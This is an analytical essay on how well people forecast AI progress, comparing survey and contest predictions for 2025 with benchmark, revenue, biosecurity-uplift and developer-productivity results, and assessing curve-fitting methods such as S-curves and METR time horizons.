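Famous quotations are a poor sample of what people predicted. If 50 researchers each name something AI will not do within two years and ten are wrong, people will quote those ten for years and not repeat the others, because it isn't news when AI still can't do something. A reader who sees only those ten quotations will think sceptics are always wrong, even though in this example only one in five was.

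People arguing for one side also collect the other side's failed forecasts. Aschenbrenner's essays cite LeCun's claim about the table and Caplan's bet about his exam to warn against doubting AI, while Marcus collects Musk's missed dates to argue against optimism about it. Undated claims such as LeCun's "never" make the problem worse, because they can only be settled by being proven wrong.

Taylor found that most of the forecasts about 2025 in her collection expected too much of AI, whereas forecasts in the researcher surveys and early benchmark contests tended to expect too little. She calls her list a convenience sample and notes that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect impressive results. Surveys also include researchers who would never have volunteered a prediction. One of her readers proposed a program that would collect every forecast by the hundred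 or so most influential AI commentators and grade them automatically. That would reduce the bias but still miss people who made no public forecasts.

### Do motives explain the errors?

Musk was trying to raise billions of dollars for his AI company, xAI, when he made his 2024 forecast, Morris reported. Marcus argues that Musk's predictions are wrong so often, and always in the direction that helps his share prices, that journalists should question his motives. Musk's record on self-driving cars and flights to Mars supports Marcus's argument. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus says Musk never responded to the million-dollar bets he offered him, including one that an investor proposed raising to $10 million.

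A claim that serves the speaker's interests may still be true. Amodei runs a company that benefits when investors expect rapid progress, but his 2023 forecast was about right. Tao and Caplan had nothing to sell, and both were too cautious. Sceptics also have reputations to protect, and Marcus has built much of his on doubting language models. People inside AI companies may also know more, because they see models before the public does.

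Knowing a forecaster's motives is most useful before the outcome is known, when listeners have to decide how far to trust the forecast. At that stage, how he spends money can be better evidence than what he says. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if a system worth trillions of dollars a year was so close. Amodei replied that companies have to order data centres a year or two ahead, and that if he planned for $1 trillion of revenue and received $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt. He was fairly confident about the technology but unsure how quickly customers would pay for it. His caution is reasonable for someone with a 50-50 hunch, but hard to reconcile with the near certainty that people often attribute to him.

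## The end-of-2024 survey about 2025

Amodei was more confident about the technology than about how quickly customers would pay for it. A survey from around the turn of 2025 suggests that these are separate forecasting problems. Its respondents predicted most benchmark scores closely a year ahead, but they expected AI companies to earn only about half as much as they actually did. Other forecasts for 2025 were too high, including experts' estimates of how much time AI would save programmers.

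### Who answered

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and received 421 usable responses, mostly from people who followed the organisers on X or by newsletter. Lifland, who had earlier competed in Steinhardt's contest, judged the outcomes.

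The respondents were not typical of AI researchers. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, according to Epoch AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every cognitive task by 2030. The 2023 survey's median forecast for a similar milestone was 2047, though that question included physical work. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

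All questions were optional, and each benchmark question came with the best current score and some information about how well people did.

### Five benchmark scores

| Benchmark | Best score shown at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
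| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On average, the median respondent expected 90% of the improvement that took place. The figure was lowest for Cybench (57%) and highest for SWE-bench Verified (127%).

Nearly four in ten respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges did, so the respondents' confidence was about right. Hypermind's crowd did much worse, but the survey covers only five outcomes, and people who gave a range may be more careful than the rest. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3%, and it may have calculated the share of ranges containing that result before correcting the score.

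RE-Bench scores the starting code 0 and an expert's reference solution 1. The median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours, so a forecast of 1.1 was bold. The result may understate what AI could do, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. Some respondents forecast more than 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven problems. Epoch AI suspects they overlooked the limit.

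The median forecast was too high on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents reasoned from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 in December. But Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because o3 had five attempts at each problem, while the rules allowed one. The best score under the rules was then 62%, so forecasts based on o3's score started about ten points too high. Faulty problems may also have held scores down. Epoch AI doubted this because the models it tested had together solved 87% of the problems, but OpenAI's audit found faults in a larger share of problems than the 5 to 10% Epoch AI had assumed.

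The largest error was on Cybench, partly because respondents were again given an outdated starting figure. The organisers told them the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. If respondents had predicted the same gain from 45%, their median forecast would have been 72%, halving the error. Many of those who explained their answers thought laboratories would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. However, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 exercises the company had managed to set up.

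The OSWorld result, 72.6%, is almost the same as the 72.4% that computer science students scored. But the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of them depend on live web pages, so the result is not strictly comparable with either the students' score or the 24.5% starting score.

### What o3 changed

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, three weeks after the survey opened, and reported that the model solved about a quarter of FrontierMath. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 after.

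The early group's median for FrontierMath was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the later group's was about 10 points above it. (Epoch AI writes "30%" and "10%", but these must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues state that o3's 24% had already exceeded the early median.) The early group therefore expected about 10% and the later group about 50%. The combined forecast of 40% was close to the eventual result, but it depended on how many people happened to answer before 20 December.

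The early group underestimated progress, much as the mathematicians who assessed FrontierMath that autumn had. A model exceeded the group's forecast for the end of 2025 before 2024 was over. The later group overreacted, as forecasters had slightly overreacted on MATH after Minerva. Part of its error came from another unsuitable starting figure, the 24% from OpenAI's own testing. Epoch AI's tests decided the outcome, and o3 never scored above 18.7% on them.

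Forecasting later did not necessarily help. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey wrote in May 2025 that the record would clearly pass 50% by December. He reasoned that three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level and that models would soon solve most of those. He now thinks he gave too much weight to o3's jump. He also thinks the difficulty levels did not separate problems AI could solve from problems it could not, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

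### Did people who expected AI sooner forecast better?

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy scores ran from about −6 to 2. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

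The AI Futures Project suggests that the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts would "naively indicate" that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. But people who expected it later forecast the same benchmarks at least as well, which weakens that inference. The disagreement over dates is often about what benchmarks measure. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away. One reason for such a view is that high scores may be poor evidence of whether AI can do a whole job, so someone who holds it could have predicted every score in the survey correctly.

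### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. That figure fell within only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges, the lowest share for any question.

The starting figure was again out of date. The organisers gave $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given a forecast of about $22 billion from the higher figure, so the outdated figure explains roughly two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year. Some respondents may have forecast total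 revenue for 2025 by mistake, but only two of the 33 who explained their reasoning had clearly done so.

Respondents also forecast how OpenAI would rate its own models for dangerous abilities. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, but it did too. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category.

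Many respondents doubted that a model could help an expert develop a truly novel threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also qualify for OpenAI's high rating by giving people with basic training in biology or a related field meaningful help in creating a threat, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 did this. The organisers resolved the question as a yes, but that is open to some dispute, because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system in April 2025 and Binksmith and colleagues had announced in May that the question would have no clear answer.

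Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in 2024 about 0.4% named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. Those with the highest forecasts expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention than they did.

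### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Biologists made a larger error about AI's knowledge of their own subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

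The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on this test. The experts therefore expected this fivefold increase in risk at least five years too late.

Forecasters erred in the opposite direction when they predicted what people could do with AI's help. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly chose which of them could use language models as well as the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

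| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual rates correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. That is too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but if the 27% forecast had been right, about 20 people with language models would have succeeded. Virologists were the least accurate forecasters, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although there were too few of them to be sure of the ranking.

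The trial does not show that OpenAI's high rating was wrong, because Active Site used models from the summer of 2025 and GPT-5.2 came out that December. Still, AI can outscore virologists on a written test well before it makes a novice competent in the lab, so a forecaster who treats these as one event will be wrong about at least one.

### How much time would AI save programmers?

METR, the research organisation that created RE-Bench, found a similar gap in software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on large projects they already worked on. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. They also described the trial to outside experts and offered them up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate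 forecast.

| Who estimated | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The developers knew their tasks well. Their forecasts of how long each would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They misjudged only the effect of AI, even after weeks of using the tools. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, so they often knew things that the AI did not. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and correcting its work. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well have saved time on small new projects.

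The margin of error was also wide, from 2% to 39% more time, but even the lower end was far from what anyone had forecast.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial soon had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed.

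METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. It estimated a 4% reduction for the new recruits, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings were larger, because the missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most. The developers' original forecast of a 24% reduction may therefore have been less than a year early, though the data are too poor to confirm it.

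Measurements from 2026 suggest further gains, but they don't repeat the original comparison. In a May survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work twice as valuable by March, up from 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. The first trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates, and METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. The task was to make a program run faster. Participants who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold gain between two models on a single task.

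### Skill, self-selection or a short horizon?

The accurate benchmark medians have three possible explanations. One is the short horizon, which certainly helped, because forecasters who know the current score and look only a year ahead have less room for error. Participants in the 2022 tournament, who looked two years ahead, made larger errors. But a short horizon isn't enough to explain the accuracy, since Hypermind's crowd looked less than a year ahead in the summer of 2022 and still missed the MMLU result by 14 points.

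Self-selection probably helped as well. The respondents followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly, and such people look skilful in any year when it does. But they underestimated Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, so they did not simply guess high on everything. Self-selection also limits the comparison between respondents with short and long timelines. Even those with longer timelines had chosen to fill in a survey for enthusiasts, so we can infer little from their accuracy about how well a typical researcher would have done.

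The evidence for individual skill is weak. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, which would be very unlikely by chance if they were a random sample of its staff. But they may not be, because the ranking names only people who agreed to be named. Scores on the five benchmarks also tend to rise together, so someone who judged the general pace correctly would have done well on most of them.

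The most likely explanation is that well-informed people can forecast a benchmark score fairly well a year ahead if they have a recent score and no single model departs sharply from the trend. The same people also forecast revenue a year ahead, and missed by almost half. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data for extrapolating practical effects. The outdated revenue figure supports this, although the Cybench figure was outdated too.

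### Did the accuracy last?

Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, came third in the survey. She had answered on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced. Planned Obsolescence later reported that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, while her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. Her errors contradicted the usual view, which she had shared, that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be. She first blamed her revenue error on misreading "annualised", then realised that she had simply tripled the outdated starting figure.

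In January 2026 she made new forecasts, including five tasks she gave about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and five she gave about 20%. If the chance of success was the same every month, these forecasts imply just under four successes by mid-August, when Planned Obsolescence scored them. Two had clearly happened. Claude had finished a Pokémon game, taking about 50 hours on its second title, and AI had solved the hardest Olympiad problem. She thought the simple story game was probably within reach and that the mathematics paper had been achieved "in spirit", for at most four successes in total.

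Her own impression was that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count does not show this, but one of her numerical forecasts does. She had expected that by December AI would succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, up from just under five hours in January. By early March that forecast already looked too low. Her forecast that the three companies' annualised revenue would reach $110 billion can't be checked until the end of December, and neither can the answers to AI Digest's survey about 2026, so it is too early to tell from either whether forecasters have corrected their error on revenue.

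*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is broader than either. It describes, period by period, how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. The project concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, while most of the descriptive predictions, such as impressive but unreliable agents, were on schedule.

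The 65% figure is an average across categories. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly kept pace. The result for programming ability depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress matched a central run of the group's model but reached only 66% of the pace on the published graph, which contained an error. The graph is the fairer standard because it is what readers saw in April 2025.

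| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |

The AI Futures Project called progress on SWE-bench surprisingly slow, but it measured that progress from 72%, o3's score from several attempts. The gain would have looked larger if measured from the best single-attempt score at the time. The starting point also affected the scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research, which was too optimistic. The group later decided that it had overestimated the speed-up at the beginning of 2025, so its new estimate for the end of that year was close to its old estimate for the start of the scenario.

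On this evidence, the group moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025, but in November 2026 it moved them earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which they called "very unexpected". In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds that AI would surpass human AI researchers before 2029. All six contributors now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

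The group's grading in early 2026 and its November reversal both rest partly on weak measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative from the published version. Outsiders can't check forecasts about the speed of AI research against a public score, as they can with benchmark forecasts, so they have to rely on a few people's reading of confidential data.

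## Forecasts made by extending measured trends

Benchmark scores are public and numerical, so a forecaster can fit a curve to past results and extend it instead of relying on judgement. From 2022 to 2025, this method was more accurate for averages over many tasks than for single tasks. Several forecasters who relied on the slower trends from before reasoning models underestimated progress in 2025.

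### Why the shape of the curve matters

The curve can relate scores to a model's release date, to the amount of computation used to train it, or to a general capability score that combines many tests. Because a benchmark score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, analysts usually fit an S-shaped curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the form

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

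where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose the best scores on a new test are 5%, 10% and 19% in its first three years. The best-fitting straight line rises by 7 points a year. On an S-curve that levels off at 100%, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) grow by the same factor every year, which is about 2.1 here.

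| Curve fitted to 5%, 10% and 19% | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 25% | 39% | 60% |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% | 33% | 69% | 95% |
| S-curve that levels off at 50% | 29% | 44% | 50% |

Both S-curves pass within a quarter of a point of all three scores, so the early data can't show where scores will level off. Small measurement errors also grow when the curve is extended. If the test has 100 questions and the best model gets three more wrong in year 3, the first S-curve's forecast for year 6 drops from 69% to 58%.

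The straight line gives forecasts that are too high once scores reach the steep middle of the S-curve. After yearly scores of 33%, 51% and 69%, it gives 87% for the next year and an impossible 105% for the year after.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI had the advantage of forecasting its own model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Shortly after training began, staff fitted this curve to small models trained in the same way:

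*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

*C* is the training computation, *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that would remain however much computation was used. The small models had each used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, but the curve closely matched GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code.

It is hard to tell from a model's loss what the model can do, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. Staff sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded their predictions before training finished. The report plots the result for one group, the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

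This is a success, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, on which a forecast would have been most informative. Small models solve those problems too rarely for anyone to measure a success rate and extrapolate from it. The report also describes a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extending it would have given a forecast in the wrong direction.

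OpenAI also knew how much computation it would use and when. Steinhardt, forecasting the MMLU record in the same year, had to guess whether anyone would release a much better model.

### Averages and single tasks

In 2024 David Owen tested how well training computation predicts scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that he could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. Averaging helps because unrelated errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 25 tasks each miss by about 15 points and the errors are unrelated, the forecast of their average will miss by about 3. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that affects every task, such as overlooking a new training method.

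*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Converting the probability a model assigns to the correct answer into a score weakens its relationship with training computation. On one set of science questions, that probability rose closely with training computation (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to about 40% when the researchers measured the probability relative to the other listed options, and fell further when they only marked answers right or wrong.

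Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because the forecaster has to predict the probabilities a model will give to the wrong options as well as to the correct one. A larger model might give the correct answer a 20% probability where a smaller one gave it 10%, and still get the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option rose from 5% to 25%.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, predicted models' performance from their scores on standard tests instead of from training computation. Among 77 public models, one general factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three factors for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues fitted S-curves to the 47 weaker models and used the curves to predict how the 30 stronger ones would do on harder tasks. These predictions were much more accurate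 than those based on training computation, probably because some developers get more ability out of the same computation than others.

They also published their curves in May 2024, before the next models came out. By September they had collected 20 new models, including Meta's very large Llama 3.1 405B, and the curves still fitted well. There is less evidence on agents. The curves predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from the scores of weaker models, but they were tested only on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection and only on GPT-4 for the other.

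This method predicts one of a model's scores from its other scores. It cannot predict when a model with those scores will exist, which is what most forecasters in the contests and surveys had to estimate.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities appear without warning as models grow, which would make extending a curve of little use for predicting them. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, but scores jumped at 13 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Extending the small models' scores would have predicted little or no improvement.

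One example is a forecasting error by GPT-3's developers. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with essentially the same design as GPT-3 and about three times as many parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵.

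| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 98% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily as the model improves, while the share of correct answers stays low and then rises sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found this pattern in GPT-3's actual answers. When they counted errors digit by digit, the jump disappeared. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers identified in BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

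Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, a smoother measure improved while the ordinary score was still flat, but they noted that they could not predict from this when the score would start to rise.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues objected that a smooth measure can improve when a model has learned nothing useful. On questions with four options, for instance, a model gets a quarter of the answers right whether it always puts all its confidence in option A or spreads its confidence evenly and then guesses. Spreading its confidence gives it a much better Brier score, though it still can't tell right answers from wrong ones. They maintain that some abilities appear only after a model's loss falls below a threshold.

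The scoring argument matters less for forecasting than it first seems, because the score that jumps is often the one people care about. Someone who needs a sum done gains nothing from four correct digits out of five. Smoother measures can give early warning, but small errors in forecasting them become large errors in the predicted success rate. For a task with 20 steps that must all go right, a forecaster who expects 90% reliability per step will predict a 12% success rate, and one who expects 95% will predict 36%.

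Ruan and colleagues got more encouraging results when they used many more models to re-examine four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including two-digit multiplication and unscrambling words. The scores followed smooth, steep S-curves, and results from models only slightly better than chance were often enough to predict where the steep part would begin. At least some of the jumps were therefore predictable, though a forecaster still needs a few models that have begun to succeed.

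These trends cover what happens as developers make similar models larger. The jump in FrontierMath scores in December 2024 came with a reasoning model, and no curve fitted to the size of earlier models could have shown when developers would introduce reasoning models.

### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in February 2025, when there was little data on reasoning models. They started with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The best models' ratings had risen almost in a straight line, so they extended that line and used an S-curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. In tests on 38 older models, this method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates. Some of those tests covered only about two months, so they are weak evidence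 of accuracy a year ahead.

An agent's score also depends on the software built around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' simple set-up and 62.2% in the best public one, so they made two forecasts where they had enough data. The results below are those used to resolve AI Digest's survey.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple set-up | Forecast, best set-up | Best result, end of 2025 |
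|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

The SWE-bench forecast was 6 points too high and the Cybench forecast 16 points too low. AI Digest's respondents made nearly the same errors. On RE-Bench the respondents did far better than the curve, but the comparison is a little unfair because the curve was based on agents that METR had done little to optimise. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1, the level of the expert reference solutions, around December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro exceeded it about a year earlier. That was within their 95% range of August 2025 to May 2033, but only a few months after its start, and the range was too wide to be of much use for planning.

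The forecasters had warned that their method did not account for reasoning models and might be too cautious. Two of the three results fit that warning. For SWE-bench, they had assumed that scores could reach 100%. OpenAI later found faulty problems in the benchmark, which may explain why their curve was too high.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale to follow progress after individual tests became too easy. They then extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI released o1. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year. Every model that set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

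Ho and colleagues used a program to search for a change in the trend's slope and found one in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. A forecaster who kept using the earlier rate would have underestimated capability by about a third of a unit more each year, nearly the difference between o1 and GPT-5.

This finding has several weaknesses. The program reported a change in 38% of simulations where there was none, and the measured speed-up was just below the twofold threshold the researchers had set. The bend also came five months before o1's release, so either the bend's date is imprecise or something besides reasoning models contributed.

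Later analyses by Epoch AI support the view that progress sped up. In April 2026, Epoch reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, with two separate straight lines fitting the data better than one. On its Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as Ho and colleagues, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The contrast between types of model is similar, with 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The same few companies' models set the records on all four measures, so the measures aren't independent.

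METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks agents can complete, based on how long each task takes skilled people. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which METR estimates it would succeed half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about 60 minutes. Over the next nine months, doubling every seven months would raise that to 146 minutes, and doubling every four months would raise it to 285. Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November, and METR (2026) estimated its time horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. The four-month rate, which came from the shorter, more recent trend, was much closer. However, this is only one pair of models, and in early 2025 the four-month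 rate was based on a single year of data.

METR's estimate of the pace also depends on which tasks it uses. In January 2026 it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

After a year, a one-hour time horizon becomes 3.6 hours at the slowest of these rates and 17 hours at the fastest. A forecaster who extends METR's trend therefore has to decide which years to include, and cannot determine by calculation whether recent years are a better guide than the longer record.

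*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) treats ability as the product of the underlying model and its training in reasoning, and argues that the training may soon improve more slowly. If so, the faster growth since 2024 would be the steep part of an S-curve, and forecasters who extended it would overestimate future progress.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR responds to a similar suggestion by saying that it has seen no slowdown and that an S-curve fitted only to its early part can level off almost anywhere. Globaia, a site that charts METR's data, gives a time horizon of roughly 17 hours for April 2026, more than three times that of Claude Opus 4.5. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that the newest models fail. Until it adds harder tasks, its trend can't show whether the pace has changed again.

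## Why the errors ran in the direction they did

Several of the forecasters who fitted curves underestimated progress in 2025 because their data predated reasoning models. Most other forecasters fitted no curve, but they also tended to expect too little progress, at least on benchmarks, language and mathematics. The largest of these errors probably happened because forecasters made too little allowance for methods that nobody had tried yet. That does not explain every error, and no experiment has separated it from the other proposed causes.

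### Starting from the current score

Anchoring means keeping an estimate too close to a number the forecaster has just seen. A Hypermind contestant, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, recalled that the site plotted the current scores, and thought this had probably pulled uninformed forecasters downwards. If he was right, forecasts should fall between the current score and the result.

Hypermind's July 2022 forecast for MMLU fits the idea that forecasters stayed close to the current score. It allowed for a gain of 5 points, and the record rose by 19. But the same crowd predicted 14 of the 19 points that the record gained on MATH. In 2021 it had also forecast that the MATH record would climb far above its current score, from 6.9% to 52% in four years. Steinhardt was not sure that his own range would have reached even 50%.

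The survey at the end of 2024 provides an accidental test because some of the starting figures it gave respondents were outdated or not comparable with the scores used to determine the outcome.

| Question | Figure shown | Better figure | Error of the median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 20 points too low |
| Annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $14.4 billion too low |
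| SWE-bench Verified, after o3 | 71.7% | 62% | 7 points too high |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | 18.7% | About 10 points too high |

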